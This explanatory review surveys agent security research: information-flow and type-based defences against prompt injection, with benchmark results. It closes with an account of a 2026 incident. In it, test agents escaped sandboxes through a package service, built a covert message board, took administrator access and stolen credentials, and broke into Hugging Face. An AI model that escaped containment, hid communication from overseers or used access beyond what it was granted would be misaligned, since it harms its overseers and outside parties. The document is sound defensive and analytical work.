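Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks they wrote, such as planning a week or sorting software issues, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of difficult command-line work. They also built 19 attack cases from the office tasks. The attacker tries to change a protected file that will later run code in 11 of these cases, and to send private data to the attacker's server in the other eight. They ran each task and attack case three times.

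The attacker was much stronger than in most tests of prompt injection, because it could choose the model's output as soon as its text reached the model. The results therefore don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists injected instructions.

They compared FLOWSH with four other defences:

- The lax sandbox allows everything.
- The standard sandbox follows Claude Code's limits on file writes and domains, including a ban on changing certain protected files.
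- The strict sandbox blocks all file writes and allows network access only to package repositories, the sites from which programmers download software libraries.
- Naive information-flow control labels the agent's conversation but can't track what a command reads, so it treats all shell output as untrusted and secret.

The results below are from runs with nobody available to approve exceptions. The attack figures exclude runs in which the attacker's text never reached the model.

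| Defence | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Naive information-flow control | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

FLOWSH completed the most work of the three defences that stopped every attack, but its completion rate on office tasks was 35 percentage points lower than the lax sandbox's. Zero successful attacks in 40 runs would alone be compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. But the attacker already controlled the model, so the test mainly checks the software for gaps. The reason to expect zero successful attacks is the rule the software enforces.

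With the standard sandbox, the agent completed 76.5% of office tasks and only three attacks succeeded, all repeats of one that changed a file. But Kim and colleagues say that this sandbox doesn't prevent data leaks. The attacks that tried to steal data all used the attacker's own server, which wasn't on the approved list. A list of approved domains can't stop an attack that goes through one of them, as the attack on Cowork did.

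In a second setting, each defence asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. A simulated ideal approver refused exactly the calls the attacker had influenced, so no attack succeeded against any defence.

| Defence | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed office task | Terminal-Bench completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
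| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Naive information-flow control | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the lax sandbox on office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. The lax sandbox is a weak baseline because in this setting it required approval for every shell command, even those that only read files. Terminal-Bench is also an easy test for FLOWSH because its task files are labelled trusted and public, which leaves little to protect.

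Some of FLOWSH's failures on Terminal-Bench were due more to the prototype than to labels. Of its 86 failed runs with the ideal approver, 21 needed a program to keep running in the background, and FLOWSH shuts down everything a command started when the command ends. Another 44 were runs of tasks that the lax sandbox never completed either.

Tracking also takes time. Nine simple commands each took 412 to 982 milliseconds in FLOWSH, excluding any wait for approval, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds in the lax sandbox. FLOWSH spent most of the extra time working out which files the command had read and looking up their labels. Over whole tasks, it took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens, partly because the agent needs instructions about labels and variables.

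### Where untrusted and secret data meet

Nearly all the office work that FLOWSH lost was on tasks that needed both untrusted and secret data. Without approvals, it completed six of the 27 runs of those tasks (22.2%), compared with all 24 runs of tasks that used only trusted data or only public data.

In these tasks, both policies forbid the agent from sending anything to an outsider, the integrity policy because the agent has read untrusted text and the confidentiality policy because it has read something the recipient may not read. In 18 of the 21 failed runs, FLOWSH blocked either a network request for this reason or a call to a connected service that needed approval. The ideal approver raised completion to 77.8%, with about 2.5 approvals per completed task.

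Schneider's theorem implies that an enforceable rule for secrecy will block some harmless actions, but FLOWSH blocks more than it has to. It gives each command a single label, so if a command opens a secret file at the end, the files it wrote earlier are also labeled secret. Some of the actions it blocks would have leaked information, though. In one failed run, the agent asked the user to confirm a meeting date instead of sending the invitation, because the date came from an email that the invitees weren't allowed to read.

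Nine of the 17 office tasks mixed untrusted and secret data, so the overall figure of 58.8% depends heavily on which tasks Kim and colleagues chose. Still, answering an outsider's question using internal documents is ordinary office work, and an assistant that rarely manages it alone will need a person available to help.

### Who sets the labels

FLOWSH enforces its policies correctly only if the labels are right. For the office tasks, Kim and colleagues labelled the project files by hand. FLOWSH treats an unlabelled file as untrusted and readable only by the user. This default is cautious, but it puts an unlabelled personal folder in the category where FLOWSH completed 22.2% of the runs.

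In their tests, Kim and colleagues labelled package repositories as trusted, although attackers can publish packages too. This does no harm in the PDF example, because the agent has already read an untrusted paper when it tries to install the package. But if the agent had read only trusted data and installed a malicious package, perhaps because it got a name slightly wrong, the package's code would count as trusted. Under the exception for trusted data, the code could then read the design document and send it to any server. FLOWSH would not ask the user about any of these steps.

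Microsoft made a similar choice when it worked with GitHub on experimental labels for GitHub's tools. The labels mark content from public projects as untrusted and content from private projects as trusted. If an employee copied a customer's bug report into a private project, any instruction hidden in the report would be labeled as trusted.

FLOWSH also gives each server one label, even if many customers share it. If a company listed a shared storage service as a permitted reader of its files, an attacker with an account there could receive the files, much as happened with Cowork. Kim and colleagues suggest that FLOWSH could tell accounts apart by the credentials in each request, but they haven't built this.

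For web pages, even one label per site is too coarse. A shop's page may contain the operator's own text, customers' reviews and the user's saved card number. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has website operators label the parts of their pages. No attack succeeded in tests on 28 mock websites, and agents completed 67.1–86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. But on a site the user trusts, SPIDES treats unlabelled parts as trusted and public, so if the operator forgets to label the reviews, it treats an instruction in a review as the operator's own.

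FLOWSH's file monitor, temporary layer and sandbox all rely on the Linux kernel as well. A kernel flaw like the one that let Claude escape from Cowork's virtual machine could defeat all three.

With approvals switched on, the guarantee also depends on the user's answers. In 39 of 45 attack runs, FLOWSH's first request for approval concerned the attack, so the user would not yet have been tired by harmless requests in that task. But in everyday use almost every request would be harmless, and users already approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. FLOWSH can show the user which files would change and where data would go, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether this helps people decide.

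### Keeping labels from spreading

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, asked whether dividing work among several agents would contain label creep, since a secret that one agent reads need not affect the others. They simulated thousands of tasks without running any language model. Using more agents reduced label creep, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. Sending every message through a central agent increased it, because that agent picked up the labels of all the others. With four sensitive tool calls out of 20, this routing raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about five percentage points compared with direct links. No arrangement stopped the spread entirely, and they conclude that agents also need ways to remove labels.

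One way is to estimate which inputs influenced an action and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that removed half of the label creep on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen3-8B. It let no attack past the integrity policy, but it missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. A missed influence means a missing label, so a system that relies on this method no longer guarantees that secret data stays with its permitted readers.

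Tether's tracking is deterministic, yet it blocks little harmless work on coding tasks. *Tether* reports stopping every attack within its scope on two benchmarks, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. These results exclude attacks that break no rule about where data may flow, and runs that involve databases or background services, which Tether can block but can't follow in detail.

More exact labels would require tracing data through the program itself to find which inputs affect which outputs. Kim and colleagues decided against this for FLOWSH because each programming language would need its own analysis, and a shell can start programs written in any language.

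## TACIT and ELBA: checking the agent's code before it runs

FLOWSH has to run a shell command to detect what the command reads, because the text often doesn't show this. A harness can check more in advance if the agent writes all its actions in one programming language whose compiler already analyses how programs use data. TACIT, by Odersky and colleagues, uses Scala. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, which uses Haskell. In both systems the agent submits a short program instead of calling tools one at a time, and the program runs only if a type checker accepts it.

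### What a type checker can reject

A type checker works out the type of each expression in a program from the types of its parts, and rejects the program if the types don't fit together. Types usually describe the form of data, such as whether it is a number or text. In Haskell, and in the version of Scala that TACIT uses, they also describe a program's effects, meaning what it can do to files, networks and anything else outside itself.

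Zhou and colleagues give the example of a public calculator in which an agent must return a whole number. A user asks the agent to delete every file on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, and the model writes a program to do both. In Haskell, a program that contains a file operation has a type marked IO (for input and output), and so does any larger program that includes it. The calculator requires a plain whole number, so the checker rejects the program before it can delete any files. It would accept a program that only computed the factorial.

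Like other static checks, this one blocks some safe programs. If one branch deletes files, the whole program gets the IO type, even if that branch would never run.

Checking code before it runs also prevents a faulty program from making some of its changes before the fault is found. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) describes a related Scala system from the same research group, in which a program can call a model to fill in a missing piece of the program's code. In one example, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number, but it writes code that subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence. Python would carry out the subtraction before the wrong type could be detected. LACUNA rejects the whole piece of code before running it, so the balance stays at 100, and the model receives the compiler's error message and tries again.

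### Working on a secret without being able to send it

TACIT uses capabilities in the usual security sense, where a program can reach a file or a website only if it holds the object that grants access. It also records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that turns one piece of text into another and may use the network capability `net` has the type `String ->{net} String`. Without braces, the type `String -> String` describes a pure function, which can compute a result but can't send, save or print anything.

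Sensitive files enter the agent's program inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can't take the contents out. It can pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result again, but `map` accepts only pure functions. For the medical letter, the code might look like this:

```
val letter = readClassified("letter.txt")

letter.map(text => findPolicyNumber(text))         // accepted
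letter.map(text => { httpPost(site, text); text }) // rejected
```

The function on the last line uses the network, so its type includes `net` and the compiler rejects it. Opening a new connection inside the function wouldn't help the agent, because that requires a capability too.

Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent may have good reason both to read a private file and to contact a model on someone else's servers. A sandbox that permits both actions can't stop the agent from sending the file's contents to that model.

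TACIT treats the hosted model that runs the agent as untrusted, so that model must not receive the letter either. When the program prints a wrapped value, the user's screen shows the real text and the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. If a task requires understanding the letter, the program can pass the wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, perhaps one on their own computer, and the answer comes back wrapped. LACUNA also lets this trusted model write code after reading the text, and the compiler checks that code under the same ban on effects.

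This removes some of the over-blocking in FLOWSH. Once FLOWSH's agent has read both a secret and some untrusted text, it can't download even a blank form without approval. TACIT's agent never receives the letter's text, so it can open the letter and then download the form. The wrapper also persists from one request to the next, whereas CaMeL's tags are lost when a value becomes part of a conversation.

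The drawback is that the agent can't read the letter, so it can't look up a specialist the letter mentions. It can prepare the completed form as a wrapped document, but it doesn't have permission to send the form to the insurer, so the user or a trusted tool has to do that.

Capabilities in types can also limit how long access lasts. To open a folder, the agent's program calls a function that creates a capability for the folder, passes it to a block of the agent's code, and cancels it when the block ends. An agent might try to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later. That function's type would include the folder's capability, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. The compiler can't predict file paths that the program computes as it runs, so TACIT's library checks those at run time and refuses any outside the folder.

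These guarantees hold only if the agent can't override the type checker, and Scala has several features that could let it do so. For example, an unchecked cast makes the compiler treat a value as having a different type, so a function that uses the network could pass as pure. TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, which bans unchecked casts and reflection, a way of finding and using parts of a program by name while it runs. Errors such as division by zero can also carry information out of a pure function. Safe mode can't ban these errors, so TACIT catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values that it can keep wrapped.

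### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues built a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with ten prompt injections, which gave 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user was the attacker and either asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator replacing credentials in an emergency. They tested each model on all 131 trials, both with and without the `Classified` wrapper. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

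| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure trials, with the wrapper | 100% | 100% |
| Secure trials, without it | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, with the wrapper | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, without it | 83.3% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Sonnet resisted all 120 injections and MiniMax all but three. The models did worse when the user asked for secrets. Sonnet revealed them in two of the 11 trials and MiniMax in eight. Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt exposed the same weakness. CaMeL and FLOWSH would not necessarily have helped, since both trust the user's request, whereas TACIT's rule for classified files applies no matter who is asking.

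Odersky and colleagues suspect that the higher completion rates with the wrapper are an artefact of their set-up, because Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injection. The higher rates probably don't mean that types make models more capable.

The TACIT paper also reports tests on AgentDojo with the same two models used in the CaMeL paper. None of 963 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one succeeded with o4-mini by the benchmark's scoring. In that case, the attacker had planted praise for a different hotel in the reviews of the one the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, and AgentDojo counts any mention of the attacker's hotel as a successful attack. Quoting them did not violate TACIT's policy, which allows public reviews to reach the user.

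The share of ordinary tasks completed varied more:

| AgentDojo setting | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call these results comparable to CaMeL's, which is generous for o4-mini. With that model, TACIT did worse in all four settings, including by more than 28 percentage points in office work. TACIT's clear win was with Gemini in the travel setting, where CaMeL almost never finished a task.

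Writing Scala doesn't in itself seem to handicap agents much. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote typed programs than when they called tools directly. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. The compiler usually takes less than a second, and at most 8% of the customer-service programs needed another attempt. But weak models can struggle badly. In the LACUNA tests, the compiler rejected 89% of the programs that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for telecom support tasks.

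### A bibliography without invented entries

Types can also control where information comes from. Zhou and colleagues consider an agent that searches the literature and writes a bibliography file in which every entry must come from DBLP, a public database of computer science publications. Language models are prone to inventing references that can look just like real ones, so a monitor that only read the file would have to look up each entry again to catch them.

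If the agent can run arbitrary code, it can skip the database and write anything to the file. A developer could instead give it a single tool that fetches an entry and writes it in one step. That enforces the rule, but the agent can no longer write code to sort or filter the entries, so the model must go through them one at a time to find, say, the earliest paper on a subject.

ELBA lets the agent write programs but gives it a small library with carefully chosen types. In simplified form:

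```
dblpSearch      :: String      -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI         -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

The symbol `::` means "has the type". `dblpSearch` takes a search phrase and returns a list of DOIs, which are permanent identifiers for publications. `dblpFetchBib` fetches the entry for one DOI, and `appendToBibFile` appends an entry to the file.

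The types `BibIO` and `Trusted` enforce the rule. `BibIO` is an effect type that Zhou and colleagues defined for this task. It covers only the library's three operations, and the agent's whole program must have this type. Haskell's general function for writing files has the type `IO` instead, so the checker rejects any program that uses it. `Trusted` is a wrapper whose constructor, the function that creates wrapped values, is hidden inside the library. So the agent's code can't create or alter a `Trusted` entry, and can get one only by fetching it from DBLP.

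Suppose the user wants the earliest paper on differential privacy. The agent can write a program that searches DBLP, fetches all the matches, sorts them by year and appends the first. If the agent writes an entry from memory instead, the entry has the type `Bib`, not `Trusted Bib`, and a program that tries to append it never starts. A program that fetches a real entry and tries to change the year is also rejected before it runs.

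Zhou and colleagues had an ELBA agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 write bibliographies on 100 computer science topics. None of its 925 citations had the wrong authors, year or DOI. An ordinary agent with the same model and a web search tool got at least one of these wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The ordinary agent also used about 65 times as many input tokens, because the model had to read search results that ELBA's programs could process as data.

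This makes one part of truthfulness, the source of a claim, enforceable by construction. The agent can still cite a real paper that has nothing to do with the topic or leave out the most important one, and if DBLP has an error, the bibliography will have it too. The rule applies only to the file. If a developer also let the agent return a written summary, the summary could describe a paper that doesn't exist, because ordinary text would be an acceptable result.

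The approach works for claims that a program can copy unchanged from a source. A developer could require that every price in a quotation come from the company's price list, or that every dose in a summary come from the patient's record. It doesn't work for a sentence that the model writes after reading several sources, because no library function can certify that the sentence follows from them.

### Sub-agents under their parent's policy

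ELBA has no separate agent loop. When a program needs the model to judge something it has found, it calls a sub-agent, which writes another program. The bibliography agent might fetch one search result to check whether its keywords were sensible, then pass the result to a sub-agent, which decides what to do next.

Haskell infers the type of the sub-agent's program from where the call appears, so a sub-agent called inside a `BibIO` program must also write a `BibIO` program. The parent can tighten this requirement, for example by asking for a plain number, which forbids all effects, but it can't loosen it. An instruction injected into a search result might make the sub-agent pick the wrong papers, but its program still couldn't write an invented entry. By contrast, agents protected by CaMeL lost part of their protection when they delegated work to each other in ordinary messages.

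Zhou and colleagues proved more generally that any property a language's type system guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs that contain agents, as long as the checker approves everything the agents write. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries a model, checks the reply and runs it. The result is an ordinary program in the same language, so the language's existing guarantees cover it. They define a property as a condition on the set of all runs a program could produce, so the theorem can cover secrecy requirements that no monitor of a single run can enforce. The theorem assumes that the type system does guarantee the property.

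The same method works for files. In another ELBA library, programs name files with values of type `Path`, which the agent can derive only from a folder it has received. The agent can narrow a `Path` to a subfolder and give the narrowed `Path` to a sub-agent. Many coding agents instead compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns, which is easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 report that Claude Code had been checking only the first part of some compound commands against its rules.

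### ELBA's worst-case attacks

Zhou and colleagues reused LIO, an established Haskell library, to control information flow. LIO gives a running computation a label that becomes more restrictive as the computation reads data, much as FLOWSH does, and stops it with an error if it tries to write somewhere the label forbids. LIO makes these checks at run time, while the type checker ensures that the agent can act only through LIO.

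Label creep would soon leave a single agent unable to act, so ELBA can run a sub-agent in its own labelled compartment. The sub-agent reads a stranger's message and returns a labelled result, which the parent agent can pass on without reading. This resembles CaMeL's split between privileged and quarantined models, except that the sub-agent can still use any tool its label allows.

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack setting, which has 21 tasks and 105 combinations of a task and an attack. All four models resisted every standard attack even with the policies switched off, so these attacks could not show whether the policies worked. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent's input contained an attack, they replaced the sub-agent's entire prompt with that input, so that the attacker's text became its only instruction. They ran all 105 combinations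 seven times, for 735 attacks per model.

| Model | Attacks resisted without policies | Attacks resisted with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

AgentDojo scored 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a particular web page. Zhou and colleagues checked all 29 by hand and found that none leaked data or broke a rule.

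The agents finished 40–48% of the tasks with the policies on and 67–76% with them off. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Garby and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of ELBA, quote its creators as saying that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". Zhou and colleagues suggest using strict policies to decide which actions need a person's approval, rather than to block actions outright.

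In the same Slack setting without attacks, ELBA completed eight to ten of the 21 tasks with its policies on, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed four to six. Without policies the two were close, at 14 to 18 for ELBA and 13 to 17 for CaMeL. ELBA took about three times as long, because it queries the model again as it reads instead of planning everything at the start. With so few tasks, ELBA's lead is uncertain for some models. The two systems also enforced different policies, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from planning as it goes rather than from more permissive rules.

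### A proof that covers the harness

ELBA's theorem has been proved only on paper, and TACIT has no proof for the complete system. Garby and colleagues go further with their agent language, LLMbda, which has a noninterference proof checked in Lean. LLMbda tracks labels at run time instead of relying on types, and the theorem covers even code that a model writes partway through a run. The interpreter that the theorem describes is also the harness that calls the model. The agent's loop is itself an LLMbda program, so there is no layer outside the interpreter like the retry loop through which CaMeL leaked.

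A language model's replies are random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in their secrets. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that an outsider observes the outcome *q* in each case, and let *d*μ and *d*ν be the probabilities that the run never produces a result, either because it goes on for ever or because a check stops it. Garby and colleagues proved that

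½ Σ |μ(*q*) − ν(*q*)| ≤ (*d*μ + *d*ν) / 2

where the sum is over all outcomes. If every run finishes, the right-hand side is zero, so the outsider observes exactly the same distribution whatever the secret is. If 2% of runs fail in each case, the two distributions can differ by at most 2 percentage points. This is a limit for one run, and an attacker who can repeat the run can learn more.

To get this guarantee, LLMbda stops programs that CaMeL would let through. CaMeL missed leaks in which a secret determined whether the program changed a public variable. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program adds a message to a public conversation only if a secret is true. LLMbda halts the program when it tries to add the message. The halt reveals that the secret is true, the kind of leak the formula allows for.

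LLMbda also has an explicit command, `endorse`, for treating untrusted data as trusted, since some tasks require an agent to act on what a stranger wrote. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can never expose a secret. Endorsing data can still let an attacker choose the agent's actions. In both successful attacks in the banking tests, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a text file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without `endorse`, the agent resisted this attack, but with the model Qwen3.7-plus it completed 30 of 48 ordinary runs, compared with 36 with `endorse`.

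### What the types don't cover

Zhao and colleagues write that "well-typed is not correct". A program can pass every check and still use the wrong algorithm, book the wrong flight or return a plausible falsehood. An attacker can also get the model to misuse access that the task needs. On AgentDojo, seven of 949 attacks succeeded against LACUNA with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 949 with o4-mini, although the researchers had tried to give each agent only the capabilities its task required. The compiler enforces the limits a developer sets but can't check whether they are tight enough.

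Timing remains a covert channel. A pure function can't send a secret, but its running time can depend on the secret's value, and Odersky and colleagues accept that an agent could leak a bit this way. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues try to rule out programs that never finish. LACUNA relies on time limits and a cap on the number of nested agents.

The trusted computing base is large. For TACIT it includes the Scala compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, TACIT's own library of about 1,000 lines, and the local model that reads classified text, which must not carry anything over from one request to the next. Odersky and several co-workers had already produced machine-checked proofs for the core of Scala's capability tracking, but they have not yet proved that safe mode delivers the guarantees TACIT needs. The tracking is also still experimental. The security catalogue requires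 a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse fully, and a compiler falls far short of that requirement.

TACIT's guarantees also depend on its libraries. Some need features that safe mode bans, such as a hidden store of earlier results that makes a function faster. A programmer can mark such a library as safe, and the compiler accepts the mark without checking it. One mistaken mark could let agents send data in a way that the types don't record. ELBA similarly relies on its library authors. If `dblpFetchBib` accepted entries from another website, they would all still have the type `Trusted Bib`.

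The compiler also can't check what external commands do when an agent's Scala program starts them, such as build tools or version-control programs. TACIT can restrict the agent to a list of approved commands, but then someone must again work out everything each command can do. Odersky and colleagues recommend running TACIT inside a sandbox when security is critical. Coding agents spend much of their time running such commands, so their safety still depends mostly on the sandbox.

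## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. They reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. The report describes it as the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents. The agents spent weeks trying to get past real barriers, and the report records which barriers held, which failed, and which had never been in place.

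### The boundary as designed

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk security work. It relied instead on what it called a "highly isolated environment". Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately.

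The agents needed to install software packages, which programmers usually download from public sites. OpenAI didn't want to allow internet access for this, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that fetches packages from public sites and stores them. The containers could install packages only through Artifactory. Some other research workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled web cache.

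A monitor can enforce "connect to the package service and nothing else" exactly, but the rule keeps agents off the internet only if the package service forwards no other traffic. Artifactory, the package service, had therefore become part of the trusted computing base, although it is a large product built mainly to store and distribute software. Many of the workloads also, by design, logged in to it with the same credential.

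### May and June: a message board and an alert

The trouble began in training, before the security test. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the documents through Artifactory and failed, leaving a file there in the process. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't access. It reasoned that agents in other environments might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking them to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

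By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. At about the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. The team did nothing about it, according to Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym combined the shared credential with another flaw and gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

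The activity continued for another week, until the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and built a new one. They stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The leaders of the incident response still didn't know how significant the message board was, although responders had found it on 27 June. Security tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs from this period that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

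### July: the break-in and the response

The repairs blocked the old route. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again. By the end of that day, they had also found a new way to leave each other messages, in a part of the service not meant for messages.

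On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out through Artifactory instead, using a previously unknown flaw.

Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet, shared them on the message board, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took more credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part, with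 its safeguards reduced for the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. The alert was about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory, not the break-in itself. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store and used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape from a container onto its host machine. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory in early July without fixing that flaw, which was already weeks old.

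On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these during its own investigation, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound traffic from its research containers, and removed Artifactory from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

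### What broke and what nobody had enforced

Some of the barriers OpenAI had in place failed. Artifactory separated ordinary users from administrators, but a flaw let agents gain administrator access. Containers should have isolated the agents' code from the machines hosting them. On 9 July, however, two agents gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their sandbox, and on 19 July others escaped from an Artifactory container onto its host machine. OpenAI's report describes no escape from a virtual machine.

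The ban on internet access failed less directly. OpenAI's network controls checked the agents' own connections and blocked one on 9 July, as intended. But Artifactory was allowed to contact outside sites, and flaws in it let agents send requests through it. Artifactory was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The network controls checked Artifactory's permissions rather than those of the agent behind the request.

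OpenAI had other expectations of its agents that no mechanism enforced. The shared credential let agents write files to Artifactory, and nothing prevented one run from reading another's files, so the first message board didn't require a security flaw. OpenAI had provided the web cache for reading web content, but on 26 May agents used it, with strangers' exposed credentials, to make changes on Hugging Face's site. After the alert on 27 June, stopping the run depended on the judgement of whoever was on call.

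The two kinds of failure need different repairs. Engineers can patch a flaw or put a second barrier behind the first. But patching every flaw in Artifactory would have left the original message board working, because the service's permissions allowed agents to use it that way. OpenAI's first round of repairs restricted what agents could send but wasn't designed to stop them from communicating, and the board was back within two days.

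People disagree about how much of this required exceptional ability. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who thinks an openly available model from 2025 with a suitable harness could have made the same kind of escape, and that people are surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Ptacek is at least partly right, since leaving notes with a shared credential takes little skill and the kernel flaw was public. But the agents also found several previously unreported flaws in Artifactory, and they got past OpenAI's repairs almost at once. Patching promptly would have closed only some of their routes.

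### Messages between isolated agents

Each agent had its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes could reach the same service. The files there would be a storage channel in Lampson's terms. *When Autonomous Agents Escape*, a post by the security company Socket, puts the traffic at over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents.

Communication between agents weakens a barrier even if it doesn't make any agent more skilled at attacking. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking a barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Only the successful agent would get out if the agents had no shared channel, but with a shared channel it can pass the credential or method to all the rest, as agents did with the Hugging Face credentials.

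The channel also connected runs that took place at different times. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model recovered secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to become administrators again. Deleting each container at the end of its run didn't prevent this, because the keys were stored outside it.

Green argues that the same thing could happen outside a laboratory. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green says a worm has two halves, "a payload that hijacks the agent" and an agent that passes the payload on. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. Green asks readers to imagine email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package service, and personal agents such as Meta's Muse in place of the test runs. Isolating each agent wouldn't stop the worm, because the agents need those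 channels for their work.

The incident supports the second half of this argument better than the first. OpenAI's agents ran on closely related models, many worked on the same set of tasks, and those that found the board were often stuck and looking for help. Personal agents, by contrast, work for different people, and companies train them to resist instructions in what they read. Green notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, but that nobody has yet seen such an attack in the wild.

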